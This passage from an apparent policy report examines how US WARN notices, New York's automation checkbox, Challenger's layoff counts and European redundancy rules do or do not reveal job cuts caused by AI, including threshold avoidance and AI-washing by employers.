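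Dismissals "for cause" do not count either. In the department's example of the company with 180 employees, if the first 30 people had been fired for poor productivity, only 40 job losses would remain, too few to require notice. The department expected workers to challenge such a mass firing. If a court found that the employer had no genuine cause, the employer would have been required to give notice. AI could make these disputes more common, because an employer could base its targets on what its fastest staff produce with AI tools and dismiss those who fall short. Someone would have to sue before a court could decide whether those dismissals were for poor performance or were really layoffs.

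Return-to-office orders can also reduce staff without dismissals. An employee who resigns instead of commuting has generally left voluntarily, unless the order amounts to a constructive discharge. If the employer is moving or merging part of its business, the transfer rule applies instead, and refusing a job beyond a reasonable commuting distance counts as a job loss. An employee who works from home hundreds of miles from the nearest office therefore has a better claim than one who lives near it.

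Return-to-office orders may not have driven out many people so far. Glassdoor (2025), the employer-review site, reports that the number of days worked from home barely changed in 2025 despite prominent mandates, which suggests that many employers did not enforce them. Glassdoor has no count of resignations caused by the orders.

### Pay in place of notice

Some employers dismiss people immediately and pay them for the notice period, as Zulily did with some of its in-person staff. Others, like Vanderbilt, keep people on the payroll but give them no work. The Department of Labor accepts the second arrangement because the Act and the regulations contain no rule on whether people must work during the notice period. People kept on the payroll remain employees until that period ends, and if the cuts are large enough, the employer must notify the state when it begins.

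When an employer dismisses people immediately without giving notice, the state may first learn of the layoff from their claims for unemployment benefits. Those claims come later if the employer keeps them on the payroll instead. Vanderbilt's second group could not claim benefits until November 16, two months after they had stopped working. Payroll records would also show them as employed until then, because they were still being paid.

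### Contractors at one site

A business can also staff a site through contractors, which divides the workers among several legal employers. Under the federal regulations, people whom a contractor employs and pays do not count as employees of the business where they work. Courts may still treat the two companies as one employer if, for example, they share owners or directors, or if one controls the other in practice.

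A worker sued after mass layoffs at a DHL Express facility in Birmingham, Alabama, which DHL had staffed through contractors. The appeals court ruled that the site was a workplace with several employers, so the layoffs did not meet the threshold for notice, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. A contractor can also be too small for the federal Act to cover. If a client hires five contractors with 80 employees each to process documents, then gives all of that work to an AI system, 400 people could lose their jobs without a federal notice.

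DHL may have had ordinary business reasons for using contractors. Employers also usually contract out work years before the layoffs, so it would be hard to show that they did it to avoid notifying anyone.

### The rise in small layoff notices

Glassdoor has the most widely quoted evidence that layoffs are getting smaller. It examined WARN notices collected by layoffdata.com from January 2015 to September 2025, excluding closures. Notices covering fewer than 50 people rose from 38 percent of the total in 2015 to 51 percent in 2025. Glassdoor (2026) puts the share at 50 percent for 2026 up to mid-May, slightly lower than in 2023 to 2025. The company uses the term "forever layoff" for repeated small cuts made instead of one large cut.

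However, the figures cover only layoffs that produced a notice. Since the federal threshold generally starts at 50 people, the small layoffs in Glassdoor's data appear because a state had a lower threshold, the employer filed voluntarily, or the layoffs were part of a larger set of cuts. Glassdoor argues that its figures probably understate the rise in small layoffs, since most states do not require notices for them. The figures certainly understate the number of small layoffs, but they understate the rise only if unreported small layoffs also grew faster than large ones, and notices provide no data on unreported layoffs.

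The share of small layoffs could also have risen without any increase in their number. If employers filed 38 small notices and 62 large ones in one year, then 38 small and 36 large in a later year, the small share would rise from 38 to 51 percent. Glassdoor's layoff notices do not show whether small layoffs increased or large ones decreased.

Changes in the law and in reporting could have had a similar effect:

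- Some states adopted their own notice laws or extended them to smaller employers and smaller layoffs during the decade, which would bring in notices that employers previously did not have to send.
- Filings go site by site, so an employer that dismisses 30 people at each of two sites shows up as two small layoffs. Glassdoor acknowledges this but could not combine such filings, because employers write their names inconsistently.
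- If employers have come to spread their staff over more sites, a layoff of the same total size would produce more small notices.
- States that record or publish their notices more completely than they did in 2015 would add filings that the earlier data missed.

Glassdoor argues that counting layoffs site by site does not affect its conclusion, because smaller cuts at more sites are still a move toward frequent, smaller layoffs. That is reasonable for a study of how layoffs feel to workers, but the counting method matters more to a regulator, who needs to know whether an employer has split up a large layoff.

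Repeated layoffs appear to be common. HR Dive reports that 78 percent of US human resources leaders in a Careerminds survey had carried out several rounds of layoffs in the past year. The result does not show how far apart the rounds were, how many people lost their jobs in each, or whether AI was involved.

### Why employers cut gradually

Employers have several reasons to cut jobs gradually that are unrelated to notice laws. Consultants told Fortune that rolling layoffs give executives flexibility, can lower severance costs and keep operations running while remaining staff take over the work. An employer introducing AI may also not know how well a system handles customers' complaints until one team has used it for several months. If it dismissed everyone beforehand and the system failed, it would be left without staff.

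Some employers also want to avoid attention. Axios' *It's a rolling layoff world* observes that small batches of layoffs let companies change strategy without attracting scrutiny. This motive is harder to separate from a wish to keep the state uninformed, because journalists often learn of layoffs from the notices employers file. Either motive would lead an executive to choose the same schedule.

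Gradual cuts are not always better for workers. Attrition spares people a dismissal, but repeated small layoffs leave those who remain wondering who will be next. Glassdoor finds that current employees mentioned job insecurity 63 percent more often in reviews in May 2026 than a year earlier.

### What would prove deliberate avoidance

To test whether people respond to a legal threshold, economists often look for bunching, an unusual number of cases just on the favorable side of it. If employers avoid the WARN Act deliberately, many more sites should lose 45 to 49 people within 90 days than lose 50 to 54. Layoffs at larger sites should cluster just below 33 percent of the staff, and second rounds of layoffs should be unusually common just after the 90 days end.

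The pattern should also vary with the legal threshold. In New York, the excess should appear just below 25 people. It should be absent among employers with fewer than 100 employees in states without their own notice law, because those employers have no threshold to avoid. The case for avoidance would be stronger if the excess appeared in a state only after that state lowered its threshold. Comparisons like these would rule out the explanation that managers simply prefer certain numbers.

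Existing research does not establish how often employers deliberately keep layoffs below the reporting thresholds. Addison and Blackburn suggested avoidance only as a possibility, and the lawyers who described it to GAO did not indicate how many employers did it. *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act* measured how many workers received notice, not how employers chose the size of their layoffs.

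A study of bunching would need the date, site and reason for every departure, including those that never led to a notice. Layoff notices leave out most cuts below the threshold. The Mass Layoff Statistics that GAO used covered only layoffs with at least 50 benefit claims, so they would miss smaller cuts. Wage records cover each worker but only by quarter, so they can't distinguish a gap of 85 days between cuts from one of 95. Employers' payroll files have the exact dates.

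Stopping just short of the threshold in one case is weak evidence that an employer meant to avoid it. RMI Titanium finished two job losses short, but it had been cutting staff since 1990 and lost $2.5 million in the first half of 1991. To show intent, workers would need something like an internal plan that set the total number of cuts and then divided it to fit the rules. They could obtain such a plan through a lawsuit, but a state labor department that never received a notice would have no reason to ask for it.

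## The reasons employers give: New York's layoff form and public announcements

New York asks employers to give a reason when they file a layoff notice. Since March 2025 they have been able to choose "technological innovation or automation", but none had done so by the end of January 2026. Employers cite AI far more readily in public. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that US employers attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI from January to November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The 2026 figure was 21 percent of all the cuts they announced. The count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new jobs.

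### New York's automation question

Governor Kathy Hochul announced a plan in January 2025 to expand New York's layoff notice requirements, saying it would give the state labor department data on technology's potential impact on workers. Clark and Foreman, in *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*, noted that her proposal did not explain how employers should present the information or how the state would use it. In March the department added a checkbox to its layoff form for layoffs tied to AI, according to Bloomberg's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). No other state had asked employers for this information before.

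The checkbox is one of 17 reasons on the form. An employer that ticks it then selects the technology responsible, such as AI or robots, from a second menu, according to Entrepreneur. The state would still not learn which tasks the technology had taken over or how many of the jobs on the notice it had replaced.

After nearly a year, the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none gave AI as the reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026) lists Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among the filers. The box on the form covers automation in general, so none of the 162 employers blamed robots or ordinary software either.

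Later reports repeat that no notice cited AI, but they don't update the total number of filers. In May 2026, National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) still gave the number of filers as "more than 160", although about 15 new employers had been filing each month. Giella, writing in December, also reports that no notice cited AI, but only for the first year. Both probably rely on the January count, which ends before AI became a common explanation for layoffs elsewhere.

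### How Challenger counts job cuts

Challenger has figures on announced job cuts back to 1989 and has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023. CME Group (2026) describes the series as a count of corporate layoff announcements based on mass-layoff data from state labor departments. Challenger also uses company statements, and union and newspaper reports when a company says little.

Two cases in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) show how the firm classifies job cuts. Visa announced it would cut 7 percent of its staff in an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger listed the cuts under AI. After adopting software from Datavant, Montefiore, a Bronx hospital system, eliminated the jobs of 12 nurses who reviewed patients' use of care. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, which hospital leaders called misleading.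 Challenger listed the 12 cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", a category for companies that attribute cuts to new technology but only allude to AI.

The Visa decision shows how broad the AI category is. A company can reorganize its work around AI without AI doing the jobs of the people it dismisses. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said of the April figures that the money for those roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the individual jobs. On that reading, the count includes companies that cut staff to pay for AI.

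Challenger assigns each cut to a single reason, and its 25 categories add up exactly to the 477,033 cuts that employers announced through July. A company that has falling sales and also gives some of its work to AI is therefore counted under only one reason. If a company replaces people with AI but cites only "restructuring", a category with 57,476 cuts through July, its cuts are left out of the AI figure.

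Challenger records the announced figure even when a company gives a range or spreads the cuts over several years. The count also covers more than layoffs. Some of the people counted will take early retirement, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report June 2026* (2026). CME Group adds that some of the cuts never take place, and that they can include attrition and unfilled openings. An employer can make all of these reductions without filing a layoff notice.

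Procter & Gamble said in November 2026 that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, led all states that month with 15,790 announced cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). Consumer products makers announced 16,807 cuts, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. Procter & Gamble probably accounts for most of both figures. If so, Challenger counted about four years of planned cuts in one month. It may also have counted them all in Ohio, because it lists cuts either where they will happen or at the company's headquarters, depending on the announcement.

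### What the AI count shows

November's AI-attributed cuts were 20,992, more than 16 times October's, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. Together with the firm's earlier monthly reports, this covers the year so far. The figures for August to October were calculated by subtracting the other months from the total.

| 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI's share |
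|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 217,362 | 27,645 | 13% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August to October | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The monthly count is too erratic to show whether AI substitution is speeding up from one month to the next. Employers are unlikely to have stopped replacing people with AI in August and started again in November, but a few large companies can change the monthly figure a lot. Andy Challenger also noted that a different group was citing AI in November, which included consumer products makers and insurers as well as technology companies.

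Part of the large rise since 2025 may come from companies naming AI outright when a year earlier they might have alluded to new technology. Challenger put 20,219 cuts under "possibly AI" in 2025, but only 12, all at Montefiore, in the first seven months of 2026. The AI category alone rose 2.6-fold from 2025 to 2026, while the two categories combined rose at least 1.9-fold. Andy Challenger has said that companies have swung from hedging to "aggressively citing" AI.

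AI's share rose faster than the number of AI cuts because the total number of announced cuts fell. DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, accounted for 293,753 of the cuts announced in 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026). Most of those cuts had ended by 2026, when government cuts were down 92 percent. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share through November would have been 12 percent.

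Reports of Challenger's count tend to omit its caveats. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) does explain that the count reflects the reasons employers give and does not independently measure the cause of each cut. But Challenger itself wrote in its December report that AI had been "responsible for" 54,836 announced layoff plans in 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated that wording in its analysis of SB 951, so legislators considering a law on AI layoffs saw employers' explanations presented as an established cause.

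### Amazon and Morgan Stanley in both places

Amazon is the best-documented case of a company that publicly linked AI to a smaller workforce but did not select automation as a reason for layoffs in its New York filing. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in 2025 that he expected generative AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce" in the next few years, according to the New York City Comptroller's *This Report Was Not AI-Generated*.

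The two statements are compatible. Jassy was making a forecast, while the filing concerned layoffs that Amazon had already decided on, and he later said the company's cuts were not really AI-driven. His forecast about coming years is not evidence about layoffs that had already happened, although *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, suggests a connection by setting it beside the 27,000 people Amazon had laid off since 2022.

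Morgan Stanley's answer is harder to reconcile with press coverage. Entrepreneur reported in a 2025 headline that the bank planned to lay off 2,000 workers and replace some of them with AI. New York asks whether automation contributed to a layoff, so replacing some workers would seem to be enough for a yes. The bank may still have answered correctly if those workers were outside New York or were laid off in a different round from the one it reported to the state.

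HR Grapevine reported that Goldman Sachs had discussed adopting AI tools, but a company can adopt AI without cutting jobs because of it. Of the three companies' records, only Morgan Stanley's suggests that the company may have wrongly left the box blank, and that evidence is weak because it comes from a headline.

Montefiore's 12 nursing job losses were too few to require a New York notice, so they did not appear on the form. The public learned of the possible AI replacement only because the nurses had a union.

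### Different months and different job cuts

Comparing 142,393 with zero exaggerates the disagreement between the two counts, because New York's stops in January 2026 and AI became the leading reason in Challenger's only in March. In January AI accounted for 7 percent of announced cuts, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026). Over 2025 and January 2026, Challenger attributed about 62,000 cuts to AI, or roughly 6 percent of the total excluding the DOGE cuts. At that share, employers would have blamed AI for about 1,700 of the 28,300 job losses in New York's notices. At the 2026 share of 21 percent, they would have blamed it for nearly 6,000.

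Most of the cuts in Challenger's count also happened outside New York. Through July 2026, Challenger listed 22,620 of the 477,033 cuts under New York, or just under 5 percent. Its state figures cannot be matched to New York's notices, because it might list a Seattle company's layoffs in Manhattan under Washington, or a New York bank's layoffs in Texas under New York.

Cuts that never require a notice would reduce the expected number further, but at 6 percent, some of the 162 employers would probably still have had reason to tick the box.

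### Whether AI is rarely the cause

The zero may be accurate. If every employer answered truthfully and automation had contributed to layoffs at 1 percent of filers, the chance that none of 162 would report it is about 20 percent. At 2 percent of filers, the chance is about 4 percent, and at 5 percent it is about one in 4,000. A truthful zero is therefore consistent with automation contributing to layoffs at up to about 2 percent of filers, but not many more. Those few employers could still account for many workers if they were large.

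Other evidence suggests that few employers lay people off because of AI. The New York Fed surveyed firms in New York and northern New Jersey and found that very few reported AI-induced layoffs, although more of them were using AI. Some had scaled back hiring because of AI. The survey is better evidence than the blank boxes because a firm has less reason to hide AI layoffs in a survey than on a public notice. The findings also fit Anthropic's interviews, in which slower hiring was far more common than dismissals. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director in October 2026 that the firm's data did not show AI replacing workers "en masse". AI could still be having a smaller effect at particular companies.

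### Why an employer might leave the box blank

An employer could have replaced people with AI and still left the box blank, because the question is unclear. According to National Law Review, the state did not amend the layoff-notice statute when it changed the form. Employers may therefore be unsure whether they have to answer, whether their use of AI counts as "technological innovation or automation", and whether AI must be the only reason for the layoffs or one of several.

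Lawyers disagree about how clear the duty to disclose is. In *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, Gutstein and Uddin (2025) tell employers that they must disclose whether technology contributed to layoffs. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until the state gives clear guidance on what counts and whether employers must answer.

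Employers gave other reasons on the form, such as economic circumstances, the end of a contract, bankruptcy, a sale of the business or relocation. A company that adopts an AI system to cut costs and then dismisses the people it no longer needs could truthfully describe the layoffs as economic.

Some employers may also want to avoid attributing layoffs to AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) warned, before the form changed, that employers' reluctance to admit AI-related cuts could defeat the policy. Embarrassment alone does not explain the blank boxes, since many companies now name AI in press releases. Admitting AI's role can also create contractual obligations. At Montefiore, accepting the union's description would have had consequences beyond bad publicity, because the union's contract would oblige the hospital to meet with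 union leaders if it was replacing staff with AI.

These doubts weaken the argument of an essay promoted by the online commentator random walker. The essay argues that AI-washing lies behind the claim that AI is replacing software engineers, and it relies heavily on the New York filings as evidence. The argument is strongest if employers believe that a false answer on the form could get them into trouble, as a false statement to a court would. An employer that thinks the question is optional risks little by leaving the box blank, whether or not AI was involved.

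### Why companies might exaggerate AI's role

Companies have reasons to talk up AI to investors. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* cites the sneaker maker Allbirds, whose shares rose about 600 percent after it announced a pivot to AI. The rise shows that investors reward an association with AI, but because Allbirds was changing its business, it isn't evidence that they reward layoffs blamed on AI. Andy Challenger believes naming AI in a layoff announcement can win over investors, though it may also put off employees and job applicants.

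In early 2024, UPS chief executive Carol Tomé linked the largest layoffs in the company's history partly to new technologies, including AI. She said machine learning let salespeople draw up proposals without asking pricing experts. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives had not explicitly connected AI to the layoffs, according to Fortune. Tomé's example is a plausible case of AI taking over a task, but it does not establish that any pricing expert lost a job.

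The Assembly committee cites the most direct evidence of AI-washing, a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by the résumé website Resume.org. Of those managers, 59 percent admitted that they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". The survey also found that 55 percent of companies expected further layoffs in 2026, and 44 percent of those, or about a quarter of all the companies, named AI as a top driver.

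The 59 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Resume.org is a business with an interest in striking findings about the job market, and hiring managers do not usually write a company's layoff announcements. Managers can also emphasize AI without inventing its role, for example by mentioning it before falling sales when both contributed. The survey shows that many managers see an advantage in blaming AI, but it does not justify discounting Challenger's figure by 59 percent or any other amount.

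One sign of AI-washing is vagueness about which work AI changes. *Human Resources Director* observes that an AI plan looks much like ordinary cost-cutting if it doesn't identify the work being redesigned. Visa's announcement that AI would reshape work fails this test, while Tomé's account of the pricing experts comes closer to passing. New York could ask employers which tasks the technology has taken over. Its form now requires employers that tick the box to name only the technology responsible, which almost any company that uses AI could do.

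### Checking one statement against the other

New York already has the information to check some of its blank boxes. It knows who filed, and company announcements and earnings calls are public. Officials could identify employers that publicly blamed AI for job cuts within a few months of filing, then ask each whether its New York notice covered the same cuts. If it did, the company would have to explain why it left the box blank. If the cuts were elsewhere, the state would know that the two statements do not conflict. This check would miss employers that did not mention AI either publicly or on the form.

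The check would work best if the state did it soon. Andy Challenger expects companies to choose their words more carefully as regulation takes shape, which would make AI's effect on jobs harder to track from announcements. New York may give them another reason to be careful. In late August 2026, legislators were urging Hochul to sign a bill requiring private employers to report on AI's effect on their workforce, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). A company that expects the state to ask about its AI layoffs has good reason to stop boasting about them to investors.

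## Redundancy notices in the European Union and the United Kingdom

European employers have had to give reasons for large job cuts, or redundancies, since the 1970s, long before New York added its automation question. They give them to workers' representatives and a public authority, so people who know the workplace can dispute them. Europe should therefore be a good place to test whether asking for reasons reveals AI substitution, but so far it has revealed little, largely because nobody publishes a count of the reasons.

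### The Collective Redundancies Directive

Directive 98/59/EC sets minimum rules that each EU member state writes into its own law. It offers a choice of two reporting thresholds. Under the first, an employer must act if it plans to dismiss, within 30 days, at least:

- 10 people at a site with 21 to 99 workers;
- 10 percent of the workers at a site with 100 to 299;
- 30 people at a site with 300 or more.

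The second threshold is 20 dismissals within 90 days at a site of any size. At a site of 1,200 people, the duty therefore starts at 20 or 30 dismissals, depending on which threshold applies, compared with 396 under the US federal law. Member states may set stricter rules.

An employer that plans cuts on this scale must first consult the workers' representatives and try to reach an agreement. It has to tell them in writing why it is cutting jobs, how many workers it plans to dismiss and in which categories, how many it normally employs, over what period the cuts will run, and how it will choose whom to dismiss. It then notifies the public authority, again giving its reasons. The dismissals generally cannot take effect until 30 days after that notification.

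The representatives receive a copy of the notification and may send the authority their own comments. If an employer blames weak sales but the staff know that an AI system now answers customers, the representatives can put that on the official record. New York's form gives workers no such opportunity.

However, the Directive doesn't specifically require employers to report whether technology contributed to the redundancies, and it doesn't list permitted reasons. An employer could describe almost any case of AI substitution as "restructuring." The Directive also doesn't require authorities to publish the reasons they receive, so researchers can't easily find out how often employers mention AI or how often workers contradict them.

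Workers' representatives do not always attribute job cuts to AI. In Catalonia, employers' collective dismissal filings covered nearly 3,000 job losses in the first four months of 2026, 36.4 percent more than a year earlier, according to Catalan News' *Increasing layoffs force thousands of workers to start from scratch* (2026). The article lists AI among the causes of the increase, but unions blamed "business decisions". Their view carries some weight because they negotiate these cuts, but they may also prefer to blame a decision that managers could reverse.

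The Directive counts some terminations that the American rules leave out. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 1998/59*, if an employer makes at least five actual redundancies, other terminations it initiates also count as redundancies. An employer that persuades 40 people to accept buyouts before dismissing others may therefore have to count the buyouts too.

### The UK's HR1 form

The United Kingdom kept its version of these rules after leaving the EU. An employer in Great Britain that proposes to make at least 20 people redundant at one site within 90 days must send form HR1 to the Redundancy Payments Service, part of the government's Insolvency Service. The Insolvency Service's *Advance notification of redundancies* gives the deadline as 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if the employer proposes 100 or more. A company that fails to notify without good cause can be prosecuted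 and fined, as can its officers.

The form asked about technology well before New York's did. The Insolvency Service's copy of a version from the 2010s lists seven reasons, including "Introduction of new technology/plant/machinery", and allows employers to tick more than one. That reason covered a new packing machine as well as an AI system, and the employer did not have to name the technology. An employer that had rearranged its work around AI could also reasonably have ticked a different box instead, for changes in work methods or organization.

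The government introduced a digital form in 2025. According to the Redundancy Payments Service's *Advanced Notification of Redundancies*, one of the main changes was a new reason for redundancies, covering the loss of a supply-chain contract or another change in the supply chain. The service did not mention removing any reasons, so the form presumably still has the technology box. Employers with several reasons decide how to enter them and may attach an explanation. As under the US Act, a supplier that lost a contract because its client switched to a chatbot could cite that loss and leave out AI.

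Employers also no longer state on the digital form how many manual, clerical, professional, managerial and technical staff they have, and how many of each they might dismiss. These groups were crude, but a notice showing that a company was losing half its clerical staff and none of its managers would have given officials a reason to ask about automation.

The published figures do not break the notices down by reason. They give the monthly number of forms, potential redundancies and employers since January 2020, according to *FOI169 Response Number of HR1 forms submitted by employers*, the Insolvency Service's reply to a freedom-of-information request. They count proposed dismissals, some of which never happen, as *Publication of data on Advanced Notification of Redundancy Scheme* (2021) notes. Some employers file because they intend to dismiss staff and rehire them on different terms. The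 Office for National Statistics (ONS) removes some of these cases, so its totals are lower.

Counting how often employers tick the technology box would not require them to report anything new. The Insolvency Service treats information about individual companies as confidential, but the older form allowed it to use the answers for statistics, and a monthly total need not identify any company. The count would share the weaknesses of New York's, but it would have a baseline from before generative AI, which New York lacks. If employers ticked the box at a steady rate for years and then more often after 2022, the increase would be worth investigating.

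UK employers can still split their job cuts, because an employer that has notified the service of one group of redundancies may treat a later group as a separate event. If it notifies 60 redundancies in January and decides on 15 more in March, the 15 appear to need no notice. The US 90-day rule, by contrast, generally combines small groups. Each UK site also counts separately, though the Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for a second threshold covering all of an employer's sites. Ministers planned to introduce that threshold in 2027.

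### What German works councils learn before jobs go

In Germany, employees in a workplace with at least five permanent staff may elect a works council to represent them. The Works Constitution Act gives the council a right to information long before any redundancy notice is due.

Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer must tell the works council in good time about plans for new technical equipment and work processes, which since 2021 have expressly included the use of AI. The employer must also discuss with the council how the plans would affect employees' work. If the council has to assess an AI system, the law presumes that it needs an outside expert, whom the employer pays.

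The employer must also show the council its present and future staffing needs and the measures it plans, including any use of people who are not its employees. Employers with more than 20 voting staff must consult the council about major changes, such as fundamentally new working methods or large job cuts, and negotiate compensation for those who lose out. An employer that withholds this information can be fined up to €10,000.

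Suppose the company with 1,200 staff lets 300 posts lapse over 15 months as AI systems take over the work. It would not have to give a redundancy notice, but a German works council should have seen both the plan for the AI systems and the staffing plan with fewer posts. Few other bodies in any country could connect the two plans so early, and the council could ask managers whether the AI systems explained the reduction in posts.

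The authorities do not automatically receive this information. The Act has employers inform the council so that it can negotiate, obliges council members to protect trade secrets, and does not require them to report AI plans to the state. Many smaller workplaces have no council. An employer may also introduce an AI assistant before knowing whether it will need fewer people, in which case the staffing plan would not show any reduction until later.

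Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that consultation gives workers no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before the employer installs it. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from a new system and improved job quality. The experiment gives employers a reason to consult early, but it does not show whether early consultation saves jobs.

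### AI in Eurofound's restructuring database

Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, runs the closest European equivalent to Challenger's count. Its European Restructuring Monitor has recorded announced job cuts and expansions since 2002. Correspondents in each country search the business press daily for cases involving at least 100 jobs, or at least 10 percent of the workforce at a site with more than 250 employees, according to Eurofound's *Methodology*. Eurofound compares the press reports with each other but doesn't question the companies or unions.

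Eurofound assigns each case one type, such as closure, offshoring, merger or internal restructuring. There is no type for automation, so AI can appear only in the written description. When the German translation company DeepL cut about a quarter of its roughly 1,000 staff in May 2026, Eurofound's *DeepL, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2026) recorded that the company's focus on AI-driven translation had prompted a move to smaller teams. A search for internal restructuring would return DeepL alongside companies that cut jobs because they had lost customers. The description also does not establish whether AI had taken over the work of the people who left.

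In *IT sector in focus*, Hurley, Sostero and colleagues (2026) searched the descriptions of more than 32,000 cases for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "big data", and found them in 164, or about 0.5 percent. That figure is a poor guide to the present because most of the cases predate generative AI. It also combines job losses with job gains. Until 2024 the terms appeared mostly when companies were hiring, and they began to appear in job cuts only in 2025.

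The researchers could not tell from the announcements whether AI had caused those cuts or whether companies were blaming it to hide financial trouble or bad management. The same doubt about AI-washing applies to Challenger's figures. Eurofound's counting rule does not resolve it, because its chart of cases that mention AI includes every job in each case, even if AI was only one of several factors. Challenger counts each cut under a single reason, so the two totals would differ even if they covered the same companies.

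Eurofound's chart also leaves out announcements that span several countries, such as Salesforce's global announcement of 4,000 job cuts in September 2025. Those cuts are a stronger example of AI substitution than most, because the company's chief executive described AI taking over functions that people had performed.

Consultation can change the number of redundancies recorded in the database. Amazon proposed 1,200 redundancies in Spain in 2025 and reduced them to 920 after negotiating with employee representatives. Press reports of the talks gave the number of job cuts, but Hurley and colleagues do not say that those reports clarified AI's role.

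The database is better suited to following the economy than to finding AI substitution. In the European Central Bank study *Tracking euro area labour market developments through restructuring announcements*, Foroni and Papadatos (2026) found that the database's balance of announced job gains and losses matched the main turning points in employment growth. But companies with at least 250 employees, which the database mostly covers, account for only about 36 percent of euro-area employment. Announced losses averaged 52,000 jobs a quarter and announced gains 33,000, even though total employment grew over the period. Foroni and Papadatos explain that companies tend to cut jobs in large, visible steps but hire gradually, so hiring rarely reaches the database's thresholds. A gradual slowdown in hiring would be just as hard to detect.

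### Job losses that leave no record in Europe

European notices cover many more layoffs than the US federal law. Four cases from earlier sections show how far the difference extends:

| Case | EU Directive | UK form HR1 | Eurofound's database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,200 staff dismissed at one site | Notice | Notice | Included if the press reports it |
| 80 of 150 staff dismissed in two equal rounds, 105 days apart | Notice for both rounds | Notice for both rounds | Too small |
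| 20 staff dismissed at each of ten offices | Notice at offices of 21 to 200 people; otherwise depends on the country's threshold | Notice for every office | Included if the press reports one cut of 200 |
| 300 posts left empty as people leave | No notice | No notice | Included only if the employer announces a large enough cut |

European authorities would hear of nearly all the dismissals in the first three cases, but not of the fourth case, which involves no dismissals. They would also hear nothing when an employer hires more slowly, stops hiring for an occupation, reduces hours by agreement, or ends its contracts with freelancers.

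Europe's rules also have a gap for temporary staff. According to EUR-Lex's *Collective redundancies*, the Directive does not apply to collective redundancies under fixed-term or specific-task contracts unless the employer ends the contracts early. An employer that hired 50 translators on one-year contracts and let them all expire once an AI system could do the work would not have to notify the authorities under the Directive.

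These gaps matter because AI seems to be affecting hiring in Europe too. Barbara Gerstenberger of Eurofound told a conference that hiring patterns had changed in the sectors that had made the most effective use of AI (The Irish Times, *Public and private sector action required to deal with AI impact*, 2026). The ECB has found that companies using AI mainly to cut labor costs hire less and lay off more staff, although those using it for research and innovation tend to add jobs (The Brussels Times, *AI not replacing EU workers on a massive scale yet, says ECB*). Redundancy notices could capture some of the extra layoffs but not the reduced hiring.

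Employers may also reverse their cuts after filing the notice. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Forrester expects employers to undo half of the layoffs they made for AI, often by rehiring offshore or at lower pay. If an employer had given new technology as the reason for its cuts, the records would still show substitution even though people were doing the work again.

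### Proposals to add AI

The main EU proposal concerns how AI manages workers, not how many it replaces. Roxana Mînzatu, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, hoped that the Commission would adopt a Quality Jobs Act in early December 2026 with a chapter on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or judge people's work. Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to require risk assessments and independent human review, and want unions to bargain over a system's introduction and design. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, adopted an opinion on AI and algorithmic management in March 2026 (EESC, 2026). Such rules could help workers learn which systems an employer uses, but rules limited to algorithmic management would not cover an AI system that replaces a team without supervising anyone.

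The UK government has chosen research and training over reporting duties. In August 2026, an MP asked how it was reducing the risk of AI displacing workers. The employment minister, Andrew Western, listed a new AI Economics Institute, free training and apprenticeships, but no requirement for employers to report AI's role in job cuts (UK Parliament, *Employment*, 2026). In November, another MP asked whether the government tracked what happened to redundant technology workers. Western pointed to ONS estimates of redundancies by industry (UK Parliament, *Unemployment*, 2026). Those estimates do not follow individual workers into new jobs or identify why they lost the old ones.

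Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*, propose an EU counterpart to the UK institute, based in the Commission's employment department. Participants in a Brussels workshop ranked the signals it should track, including vacancies for junior staff and the use of AI in each occupation. Data on junior vacancies would cover hiring, which redundancy notices leave out. To link changes in these vacancies to AI, the body would need reliable figures on who uses AI. Goodger and Wierzbicka note that AI companies hold those figures, and want the EU to require the companies to give researchers access.

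## What companies disclose to investors

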